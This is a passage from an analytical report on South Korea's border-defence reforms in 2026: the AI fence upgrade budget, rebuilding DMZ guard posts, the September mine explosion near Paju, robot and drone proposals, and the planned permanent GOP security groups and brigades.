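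The only clear figure is for the AI upgrade of the GOP line. Even before the defence committee's cut, the 50 billion won planned for 2027 was about 0.2% of the equipment budget. By comparison, the ministry budgeted 33 billion won in 2026 for a scheme to teach every soldier to fly a drone, which includes 11,265 commercial drones for training.

The full upgrade would cost 465.1 billion won, roughly 2% of one year's spending on equipment and less than a quarter of the price of the underground data centre. South Korea can afford it, and a larger budget would not have made the equipment pass its tests. But each year of delay leaves the Army less time to observe the new system over several winters before it starts removing guards. If the equipment entered service in 2029, the Army would have about a year of results before the first phase of the reform ends in 2030.

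## Guard posts and robots inside the Demilitarized Zone, March to October 2026

The Army patrols two kilometres of overgrown, partly mined ground north of the GOP fence. It wants machines to do more of this work too, starting with the guard posts.

On 19 September 2018 the two Koreas signed a military agreement to reduce the risk of accidental clashes. Some of their guard posts were within a kilometre of each other, close enough for one soldier's shots to start a firefight. The two sides agreed to withdraw from every post in the DMZ, starting with 11 each, according to Asia Business Daily's *Announcement of Mutual Verification on GP Withdrawal by Moon Government Was Fabricated* (2024). Each side destroyed ten and left one standing but empty. The South had about 60 posts and the North about 160, so equal cuts removed a much larger share of the South's posts.

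South Korean inspectors visited the North's posts that December, and the defence ministry said it had confirmed the destruction of the posts' underground facilities. A member of the inspection team later told the opposition lawmaker Yu Yong-weon that the team had not confirmed some areas. If the North kept its bunkers, it could return much faster than the South.

The North returned to its guard posts after declaring the agreement void in November 2023, and brought heavy weapons such as recoilless rifles. By May 2025 the South had put up temporary replacements for its own posts at a cost of 19.5 billion won. On 30 March 2026 an official told Asia Business Daily that permanent rebuilding would begin that year with one post under the Army's 5th Corps, due to be finished in 2029.

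No soldiers will live in the new post in peacetime. A tower will carry cameras, lidar and a radar designed to detect people through leaves. Radar of this kind generally uses longer radio waves than ordinary surveillance radar. Operators elsewhere will control the post's weapon stations. In an emergency, reconnaissance drones will take off from a bunker with a roof that opens.

The pilot will cost 14.4 billion won, about eight times the cost of each temporary post if the 19.5 billion won covered all 11. Rebuilding all 11 posts at that price would cost about 158 billion won, a third of the cost of the AI upgrade for the entire GOP line.

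An empty post also has no soldiers to send after someone, which was the problem in January 2022 when the man walked north. The new post would have the same problem, because a grenade launcher is no help in stopping someone who may be a defector. A drone could at least follow the person until a patrol arrived. Repairs would also be awkward, since technicians would need the UNC's permission to enter the DMZ whenever a camera failed.

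### North Korea's border fortification

The military presented the faster rebuilding as a response to North Korean construction. In January 2024 the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, called for step-by-step measures to cut the border area's links with the South. North Korean soldiers then closed and mined roads, including roads that the two sides had cleared in 2018 for a joint search for war dead. Yang's *North Korea More Than Doubled Landmine Deployment* quotes an estimate that the number of mines and the area they cover had more than doubled since before the agreement.

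North Korea's work in the Demilitarized Zone has spread since April 2024. *MDL 남쪽 10m의 경고…줄어드는 병력, 다가온 위협* (김, 2026), a column by a defence researcher at Sungkyunkwan University, lists mine-laying, clearing vegetation, and building military roads and wire fences. *North Korean Troops Suffer Landmine Casualties in DMZ* (CISR, 2024) reported that mines had repeatedly killed or injured soldiers doing this work in the first half of 2024.

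Mines and bare ground obstruct both an attack from the South and North Koreans trying to leave. The cleared strips should help South Korean cameras, which have less foliage to see through. The mines are harder to deal with because a camera may record soldiers digging but can't show what they buried once the grass has grown back.

### The explosion of 21 September

In September 2025 the South Korean military noticed changes in the ground near the MDL at Paju, north-west of Seoul, and suspected that North Korean soldiers had laid mines there. Eighteen soldiers from the 25th Infantry Division were clearing a new path on 21 September 2026 so that the UNC could inspect the site. Bahk (2026), in *Military says NK mine almost certainly caused DMZ blast, vows response*, reports that two mines exploded about ten metres from the site.

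One blast badly wounded a sergeant, and the other badly wounded the battalion commander leading the operation, who reportedly lost a foot. A third soldier had lighter injuries. Helicopters took all 18 to a military hospital.

Yu said the same day that the site was near a minefield the North had laid south of the MDL. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, saying the site was some distance from the North's mine-laying areas (이, 2026, *북한 설치한 지뢰 폭발로 군 3명 부상?*). A week later they said the blasts were ten metres from the suspected mine-laying area. Either their first statement was wrong or it covered only minefields the military had already confirmed.

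Investigators from the South Korean military and the UNC began securing a route to the site on 26 September. Three days later they found a live North Korean mine there, and on 30 September the UNC announced that the armistice had been violated. The Joint Chiefs published the final findings on 5 October (Jung, 2026, *Seoul concludes North Korea responsible for DMZ land mine explosions*). Satellite positioning put both craters and the live mine about ten metres south of the MDL. Fragments from the soldiers' bodies were made of the same material as North Korean plastic mines recovered earlier from the Imjin River.

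The military had also found explosive residue on the soldiers' protective gear but no steel fragments, which South Korean mines normally scatter. It had no record of laying mines there. Floods do carry North Korean mines south, but the live mine lay three centimetres underground, and the spacing between it and the craters matched a deliberately laid minefield.

This is good evidence that North Korean soldiers laid the mines where they exploded. The date is less certain. The Joint Chiefs' vice chairman, Kwon Dae-won, said the UNC believed the mines had been there for less than 12 months, but 김 reports that the joint assessment was at least 12 months. Bahk (2026), in *Questions remain over when NK mines were planted in DMZ*, had earlier quoted officials who thought the soil and roots showed the mines had been there for more than a year. Mines laid when the ground changed in September 2025 would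 have been almost exactly a year old. A later date would be more worrying for the South, because it would mean North Korean soldiers had returned to a place already under suspicion without being stopped.

It is also unclear whether they knew they were south of the line. MDL markers are missing in places, and South Korean officials did not rule out that the North considered the spot its own. The line was drawn on armistice maps at a scale of 1:50,000, so a pen stroke half a millimetre wide covers 25 metres of ground. An honest mistake of ten metres is therefore possible, though the mines would violate the armistice either way.

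Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called the incident an "obvious self-staged farce" and denied that the North's soldiers had ever crossed. The South demanded an apology, began removing mines on 5 October and said it would continue unless the North removed them itself. Two days later, Yu told the defence committee that the North had probably laid hundreds of mines south of the line, according to *MDL 이남에 北지뢰 수백발 매설… 유엔사와 공동 조사* (이, 2026).

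Some critics blame the guard post withdrawals. *9·19가 묻은 지뢰, 5년 뒤 터졌다* (오, 2026) reports a claim that the site went unwatched for about five years after the South left its posts. Five years from the end of 2018 would end in late 2023, before the period when the mines were most likely laid. The military also noticed the disturbed ground but took a year to send anyone to look, a delay that better cameras would not have shortened.

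### The dispute over the operation

The explosion quickly became a partisan issue, with the opposition People Power Party accusing the military of delaying the investigation and covering up the cause. Its lawmakers ridiculed the official phrase "terrain changes", and one asked whether rain had made a new stream. According to 조 and 김 (2026), in *DMZ 지뢰 사고 '늑장 대응' 공방⋯여야, 내일 국방위서 '격돌'*, the lawmakers also asked why the military had not accepted the UNC's request for a quick investigation.

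The ruling Democratic Party replied that investigators needed a safe route first, and Defence Minister Kang Shin-chul denied any deliberate delay or concealment. The live mine found on 29 September supports the case for caution, but it doesn't explain why the military avoided saying "suspected minefield" when that was the reason for the patrol.

On 19 October, at the parliamentary audit where the Army presented its border units, Democrat Park Sun-won alleged that political pressure lay behind a decision to give the operation to the 25th Division instead of the 21st, the division first under discussion. In *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 지능형 전환… DMZ 지뢰 작전 공방에 갇힌 계룡대*, 이 (2026) reports that the suspicion concerned Yu. The opposition called the allegation a far-fetched political attack.

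Each front-line division guards its own sector, so a change of division probably also meant a change of location. Lawmakers may properly press the Army to investigate a suspected minefield, but choosing the unit and judging when the ground is safe are military decisions. Determining whether anyone overstepped that limit would require the orders and messages from before the operation, which do not seem to be public.

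### Kim's proposal to Brunson

On 14 October, Army Chief of Staff Kim Kyuha said he had responded to the explosion by telling General Xavier Brunson that "robots and drones should go in instead" of soldiers. Brunson commands US Forces Korea and also the UNC, which would have to let the machines into the DMZ.

*Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) quotes Kim as saying that Brunson agreed and that both thought the machines needed thorough testing first. Brunson's side of the conversation is known only from Kim's account. Kim also said the change would take time and acknowledged gaps in the technology.

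His main concern was that a robot or drone might stray over the MDL and cause an incident. The UNC has already found that the South violated the armistice by flying drones over the North in 2022, although the armistice's rule against crossing without authorisation refers to a "person" and might seem not to cover machines. North Korean soldiers who saw a four-legged robot approaching would also have no way of knowing whether it was lost, and it might be armed.

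The September site was ten metres from the line. A drone moving at ten metres per second covers that distance in one second, before an operator is likely to react. A walking robot would take about ten seconds, and engineers can program it to stop when it loses contact. They can also program either machine not to pass a given coordinate, but this only works if the machine can determine its position. Trees weaken satellite signals, and North Korea has repeatedly jammed them. Without those signals, a robot can estimate its position from its own steps, but with an error of 2% of the distance walked, the estimate would be off by ten metres after half a kilometre.

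A cruder solution is to tether ground robots with cables. If soldiers anchor a robot 100 metres from the MDL on 80 metres of strong cable, it can't reach the line, whatever its software does. The cable would also carry video and commands that the North could not jam, although it would snag on bushes. Drones are harder to tether and may have to stay further from the line.

Mines are also hard to find. Plastic mines contain little metal, so ordinary detectors can miss them, as 김 points out. A heavy enough robot walking ahead of a patrol would set off some mines, and losing the robot is much better than having a soldier lose a foot. But the robot's feet touch only a small part of the path, so a soldier behind it could still step on a mine it missed. The robots would need ground-penetrating radar or another sensor that can detect buried plastic, and the Army would need to know how often that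 sensor misses mines in wet soil and among roots.

The Army, the ministry, the Joint Chiefs and the UNC are studying how to use the robots safely. The Army is also exploring digital replicas of the terrain, in which engineers could cut off a simulated robot's satellite signal thousands of times without risking an incident. A replica can reveal software faults quickly, but it is less useful for predicting how a real robot behaves in mud unless its designers have measured the ground conditions.

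The UNC brigade disputed in August is separate from South Korea's planned border security brigades. The UNC planned to combine the staff of its Military Armistice Commission with the Joint Security Area battalion and other units under one colonel. The brigade would supervise the armistice and guard the meeting area, not the GOP fence. Asia Business Daily gives its tentative name as the "Security and Armistice Enforcement Brigade". Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, said the plan had been dropped, but the UNC maintained that it was still going ahead.

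### The October exercise

On the day Kim described his talk with Brunson, the Army demonstrated drones and AI software to reporters at a training ground in Yangpyeong, east of Seoul. Nineteen reconnaissance drones searched for a simulated enemy and sent live video to a command post. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) reports that AI software recommended weapons, the battalion commander gave the order, and a mortar fired. Three drones carrying grenades then attacked simulated troops.

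The minefield crossing was the part of the event closest to Kim's proposal. Unmanned vehicles and drones checked the ground and looked for enemy positions while other drones laid smoke. Combat engineers then cleared a passage, and an unmanned team went through ahead of the tanks. Four-legged robots also advanced in front of soldiers. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) reports that the event included 85 systems, some of them prototypes.

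The exercise showed that the equipment could work together at least once, on ground the Army had chosen, but it gave no failure rate. A robot that missed one buried mine in five, far too many for a patrol to follow it safely, would still find every mine in a ten-mine demonstration about one time in nine. Organisers also know where they have put the mines, and nobody in Yangpyeong had a reason to spend a year hiding them or to seriously try to jam the robots.

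The task at Yangpyeong also differed from a peacetime patrol in the DMZ. The machines broke through a defended minefield under cover of smoke and explosives, as they might in a war. A patrol has to search slowly without firing and turn back before an unmarked line. A more relevant test would put the robots on steep, overgrown ground for several weeks, with an imaginary MDL across it and a team trying to make them cross it.

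Army leaders acknowledged that they were short of operators and had trouble connecting the systems. Each drone now needs its own operator, and the Army wants one person to supervise several. This would require fewer soldiers, but an operator watching five screens could easily miss a drone drifting north near the MDL.

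## The security brigades announced in October 2026

Five days after the Yangpyeong demonstration, the Army presented its border plan to the National Assembly's defence committee at Gyeryongdae, the military headquarters. On 1 October 2027, the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions will each form a GOP security group, a permanent unit whose only task is to guard the division's stretch of fence. Hwang reported that the Army will assess how the groups work before creating the larger GOP security brigades. Each brigade would guard an entire corps's stretch of fence, which Park described as unifying a task that the divisions now run separately.

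The Army told the committee that it would rely less on manpower by reorganising its units and improving the guard equipment. The equipment is late, and the AI upgrade for the GOP line has no supplier. The first groups will therefore probably start with much the same cameras and fence sensors that the rotating brigades use now, and will need about as many people to watch them.

### Who would do what

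| Task | Today | GOP security group | GOP security brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the fence | The division's brigades in turn | A permanent unit in each division | A permanent unit in each corps |
| Training for battle | Troops who are not on guard | The division's combat brigades | The divisions' combat brigades |
| Commanding the guards | Brigade commander, under the division | Group commander, under the division | Brigade commander, under the corps |
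| First response to an alert | The company's reaction team | Probably the group's own team | Probably the brigade's own team |
| Lowest commander over both the guards and the combat troops behind them | Often the brigade commander | Division commander | Corps commander |

The Army says the change would let combat units concentrate on training, but a permanent guard unit doesn't free any soldiers by itself. For example, at today's average of 88 guards per kilometre, a division with 7,500 infantry in three brigades and 30 kilometres of fence would need about 2,600 people on guard. That leaves 4,900 for other work whether or not the brigades rotate. Under rotation, every soldier spends about a third of his time on guard. With permanent guards, 4,900 soldiers train without interruption, while the other 2,600 do very little combat training.

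That can still be a good exchange, because a battalion that has practised attacking alongside tanks and artillery loses some of that skill during months at the fence, and some of its conscripts finish their service in the meantime. The change would improve training but leave the Army with a guard unit that is less useful in a battle. It would free more troops for other duties only if the guard force shrinks. At the density planned for 2040, the same 30 kilometres would need about 720 guards.

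The 22nd Division should benefit most, because in 2021 it had all three brigades on guard and none in reserve. But it also has 70 kilometres of coast, and a group that guards only the GOP line would leave the coast to the rest of the division, so some of its combat troops would stay on guard duty until the Coast Guard takes over. The ministry doesn't expect that before the 2030s.

### Knowing one stretch of fence

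Suppose conscripts have 16 months left to serve when they reach their unit. If the unit guards the fence for six months and then leaves, its soldiers average three months' experience of that sector during the rotation, and most have none on the first day. In a permanent unit with a steady flow of recruits, the average would be eight months. About one soldier in sixteen would leave each month, so there would always be someone to teach newcomers local details, such as which alarm goes off when the wind blows from the east.

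Sergeants would gain more from permanent postings than conscripts. A sergeant who stayed for five years would see the same gully flood every year and could learn how each camera fails. Several past breaches involved faults that experienced permanent staff might have corrected, such as the drains missing from the 22nd Division's list in 2021 and a clock that showed the wrong time in January 2022. A brigade that is about to leave also has less reason to start a tedious repair.

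Rotation also helps expose neglect, because an incoming brigade has to inspect the sector and will be blamed for its predecessor's failures if it doesn't report them. A permanent unit could leave a sensor broken for years and stop noticing it. The Army would need to replace the handover inspection with visits from outsiders, who would preferably arrive unannounced and try to get through the fence.

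The combat brigades would lose their knowledge of the ground. Today many of their soldiers have walked the paths by the fence at night, and they would fight just behind it in an invasion. Conscripts leave after 18 months anyway, so the lasting loss would be among officers and sergeants. Regular exercises near the fence or posting officers to a guard unit for a year or two could preserve some of this knowledge, but both would use a little of the training time that the reform is supposed to free.

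### Boredom and pay

Guarding a fence where almost nothing happens is dull, and a permanent guard would do it for his entire service. Rotation relieves the monotony over months but does little to keep a guard attentive during a shift. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. Changing the person at the screen every half hour would help in both permanent and rotating units, if the company has enough people.

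Isolation may be a greater danger than boredom. In June 2014 a sergeant in the 22nd Division killed five fellow soldiers near a general outpost (GOP) and later said that others had bullied him. A conscript who is bullied at an outpost can at least look forward to his unit rotating out. In a permanent unit, the Army would have to move soldiers between outposts or to the rear, and commanders would have to notice when someone needs to move.

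The plan's main advantage depends on keeping career soldiers, who can leave the Army altogether. Those on guard near the DMZ, from sergeant first class to lieutenant colonel, receive a special-duty allowance of 90,000 won a month, or about 3,000 won a day. *북한과 가까운 DMZ 지키는 군인들 하루 수당 고작 '3천 원'...커피값도 안 된다* (김, 2026) reports that the allowance last rose in January 2011, from 80,000 won. A year's allowance is less than 2% of the 60 to 70 million won that the ministry wants to pay senior sergeants.

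Tripling the allowance would cost about 13 billion won a year even if all 6,000 guards planned for 2040 were career soldiers, compared with 465.1 billion won for the AI upgrade. But a higher allowance may not be enough to keep officers in the guard units if promotion boards prefer those who have commanded combat troops. Ambitious captains would then avoid the units or leave as soon as possible, and the Army would again be rotating the people it most wanted to keep in place.

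### When the guards need help

The company's reaction team usually goes to the fence first, and a permanent unit would presumably keep such teams. The difficulty starts when the team finds tracks and needs several hundred soldiers to search the valleys to the south.

Today a brigade on guard usually has troops behind the fence as well as on it, so its commander can send reinforcements without asking another unit. Once the guards belong to a separate group, the lowest officer with authority over both them and the combat brigades is the division commander. With a corps-level brigade, it is the corps commander. Each step up adds a headquarters that has to understand the alert and make a decision.

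If an intruder already has a 20-minute start, a further five-minute delay enlarges the search area by more than half. The Army could avoid the delay by putting some of the search troops under the guard brigade's command, or by letting the brigade's commander call on a named battalion directly. It could rehearse either arrangement before 2027. The choice will also determine how useful the 16,000 soldiers withdrawn from the fence are as reaction forces.

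After warning of an invasion, the guards would have to hand over to the combat brigades and fall back through their positions. Moving one unit through another at night is dangerous even without an enemy close behind, because frightened soldiers may shoot at anyone who approaches from the north. Both units need to agree on signals and routes through the minefields and practise using them together. Rotation has given many soldiers experience of both positions, but permanent guards and combat troops would have to get it from joint exercises.

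Corps command could also bring more consistency, since one headquarters would write the procedures for several divisions. But practice can still vary with the corps commander, as it did with the loading of live rounds. After the 1st Corps was criticised because soldiers on guard had not loaded live rounds, the defence ministry inspected other front-line corps and found similar cases. *'실탄 미장착' 전방군단 더 있었다* (김, 2026) reported on 5 October that some units had soldiers carry ammunition for certain weapons without loading it, although nobody had changed the guidelines or issued a written order. Higher headquarters had failed for years to stop the practice.

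Two weeks later the Army proposed to put the whole guard task under the same corps headquarters. A corps brigade would make rules uniform within its corps, but they could still differ between corps. Preventing that would require common rules for the entire line and someone above the corps to check that they are followed. A permanent brigade would make responsibility clearer because its commander couldn't blame a unit that had previously guarded the sector.

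### Earlier ideas for specialised guards

The military had a chance to separate the guard task from the combat units in 2021, after the swimmer came ashore in the 22nd Division's sector. Yang reported in *Can the Military Remodel the 22nd Division?* that the defence ministry's reform office led a review of the division's structure, with specialists from the Joint Chiefs and Army headquarters. The ministry then chose to reinforce the division and try out AI, as Asia Business Daily reported, but neither measure ended the rotation of guard duty.

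The ministry doesn't seem to have explained why it stopped there. One likely reason is that a division with every brigade already on duty had no spare troops to form another unit. The ministry also hoped that AI would soon make the existing arrangement easier to sustain, and it was closing other units, including the neighbouring 23rd Infantry Division, which it disbanded that year.

The Army replaced the 23rd Division with the 23rd Security Brigade, which guards part of the east coast. The brigade is a working precedent for a unit that specialises in guard duty, although it guards beaches and does not face a hostile army across a fence. The Army already has its record on retention, morale and missed alerts, which would be useful for assessing the GOP plan.

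In May 2024, when North Korea had almost finished restoring its guard posts, the South Korean military considered using special forces as guards. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Moves to Restore GPs After 'Military Agreement Termination'* reported that a special forces regiment might take on guard operations around the South's posts in the DMZ, and called this emergency reinforcement unusual. It would have been a poor model for a permanent guard because it would have taken highly trained combat soldiers away from their main job, which the October plan is meant to prevent.

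The ministry's June 2026 outline already included corps-level guard brigades. In October the Army said it would first form the two smaller divisional groups, and promised an assessment before it forms the brigades. This is more cautious than reorganising a whole corps at once, because if a group does badly, the division can return its soldiers to the combat brigades and resume rotation.

The Army's shrinking size helps explain why the idea has returned. When the Army closes a front-line division today, the neighbouring divisions have to guard its stretch of fence on top of their other duties. A corps brigade could keep guarding the same stretch however many divisions remained behind it. The Army presented the reform mainly as a way to improve training, but this continuity may be the better argument, since the Army expects to keep losing units.

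### Testing the first two groups

The Army has not announced how many soldiers the groups will have, how many will be career soldiers, what equipment they'll use or what they'll cost. The term "group" doesn't specify a unit's size in the South Korean Army. For the 22nd Division's land front, the strength could range from about 720 soldiers, at the density planned for 2040, to about 2,600, at today's density. A group of close to 720 would test the troop cuts as well as the use of permanent guards, before the equipment meant to justify the cuts has passed its trials.

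The criteria and length of the assessment are also undisclosed. Crossings are so rare that a year without one would be almost no evidence of how well the new units work. At the average rate since 2012, two divisions with a combined total of about 60 kilometres of fence would see a crossing roughly once every two and a half years. The chance of no crossing in either sector in the first year would be about two in three, or slightly lower because the 22nd Division has had more than its share of crossings.

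The Army could compare detection rates by staging crossings, sending soldiers over the fence on randomly chosen nights in the two groups' sectors and in comparable sectors where brigades still rotate. It would need about 200 attempts under each arrangement to have a good chance of telling a detection rate of 90% from one of 80%. For the two groups, that means about two attempts a week in each division for a year, which would be a lot of work for the testers but also excellent practice for the guards.

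The Army wants to improve more than detection, so it would also need to time the arrival of search troops after a request for help and compare the combat brigades' results in field exercises before and after the change. Resignations and transfer requests among sergeants would show early whether the permanent units can keep their people. The evaluation would need to last at least a full year, since a group that performs well in October may struggle with frozen equipment in January or with leaves in July.

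New equipment could make the comparison unreliable. If the groups get AI cameras while the rotating brigades keep the old ones, a better result might come from either the cameras or the people. Kim said in April that AI was going to two divisions, but didn't name them. If he meant the 5th and the 22nd, the Army should give the same equipment to at least one rotating brigade. If he meant other divisions, the delay in the main AI upgrade lets the Army test the new organisation separately from the new equipment.

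The 22nd and 5th Divisions can't represent the whole line. The 22nd guards the mountains and coast at the eastern end, and the 5th guards hilly country further west, but neither covers the estuary and low ground near Seoul. The Army has given no date for the first corps brigade. If the assessment lasts a year and its results take a few months to study, a decision could come in early 2029, shortly before the first phase of the wider troop reform ends in 2030.

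### The plan to make every unit "smart" by 2034

At the same hearing, the Army reported a much broader plan to turn all its units into AI-supported "smart units" by 2034. The plan would connect information systems that now work separately, so that commanders and software can use the same data. 오 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 'AI 스마트부대' 전환*, describes a single handheld terminal for tasks ranging from personnel and supply paperwork to flying drones and processing targets.

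The terminal would look like a smartphone and show the tactical situation in real time, according to 이. A linked platform would let staff remotely manage buildings and equipment at isolated posts. The Army also wants "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps without a person prompting each one, to look for signs of trouble in a unit's daily operations and help prevent accidents.

Remote maintenance may be the most useful item for the GOP line. The 2020 breach involved a loose screw in a sensor, which nobody had checked for since the sensor was installed. Software that flagged a sensor for staying silent during a storm while all its neighbours sounded might have brought a technician months earlier. A single terminal is convenient for a soldier who now has to use several systems. But losing one to an infiltrator would be serious, particularly if it holds patrol plans and controls drones,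 so the Army will need a quick way to lock a stolen terminal.

The smart-unit plan is separate from the AI upgrade of the GOP fence, although both involve the 9th Division. The Army had completed trials of smart-unit systems in that division and elsewhere by 2024. A year later, the bidders for the fence upgrade failed their field test in the same division's area. Success in the smart-unit trials is therefore not evidence that software can reliably detect a person at the fence.

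이 writes that the Army would set up trial systems "next year" at one corps-level unit, one GOP site and one guard post, and expand in stages "from 2027". The article was published in October 2026, so "next year" would be 2027, the same year the expansion begins. The simplest reading is that the three trial sites are the first stage of the expansion. The wording may instead come from a document written in 2025, in which case the trials were planned for 2026. The end date is 2034 under either reading.

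If the trials and the expansion start in the same year, the Army will have to order equipment for other units before it has run the trial sites through a winter. That is tolerable for office software, which programmers can correct later, but much riskier for anything that handles targets. The Army hasn't named the GOP site. Putting it in the sector of one of the new security groups would be tempting, but it would make the assessment of that group harder to interpret.

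### Since the announcement

From the start, other military issues drew attention away from the brigades. At the hearing on 19 October, lawmakers argued over the operation that led to the September mine explosion and over the merger of the military academies. Hardly any of the recorded political debate since then has been specifically about permanent guards.

A week later, at the committee's final audit session on 26 October, the opposition lawmaker Sung Il-jong questioned Defence Minister Kang Shin-chul about a breach from the south, as 유 (2026) reported in *與 ‘전작권 조속 환수’ 野 ‘안보 공백 우려’*. A woman in her thirties had crossed the civilian control line and reached the GOP fence. The area between the line and the fence, which is supposed to be closed to strangers, is up to eight kilometres wide.

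A better fence sensor would not have stopped her on the way. The man who went north in January 2022 also passed a camera near the civilian control line, hours before he climbed the fence. The Army hasn't said who will staff the checkpoints and watch the ground between that line and the fence. If the combat brigades keep the job, they will be less free to train than the Army suggests. If the new groups take it on, they will need more people than an estimate based on the length of the fence would allow for.

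Most of the session on 26 October was about the planned transfer of wartime control over South Korean forces from a US general to a South Korean one. Kang maintained that his forces could take over immediately without leaving a military gap. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the GOP brigades, or on whether 6,000 guards will be enough. He inherited both ideas from Ahn's ministry and has not dropped them so far.

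In November, the defence committee voted to cut the fence upgrade's 2027 budget by about 90%. The cut did not apply to the brigades themselves, but it made them less likely to have the new equipment in their first years.

On 1 December South Korea announced new appointments to six of its eight four-star military posts. In *Six new four-star generals*, Hwang (2026) called this Kang's first major shake-up. Most of the country's top commands will have changed leaders less than a year before the first groups start work. The new commanders have some freedom to reconsider a plan that others drew up, and before October 2027 they could most easily change the strength of the groups and the terms of their assessment.
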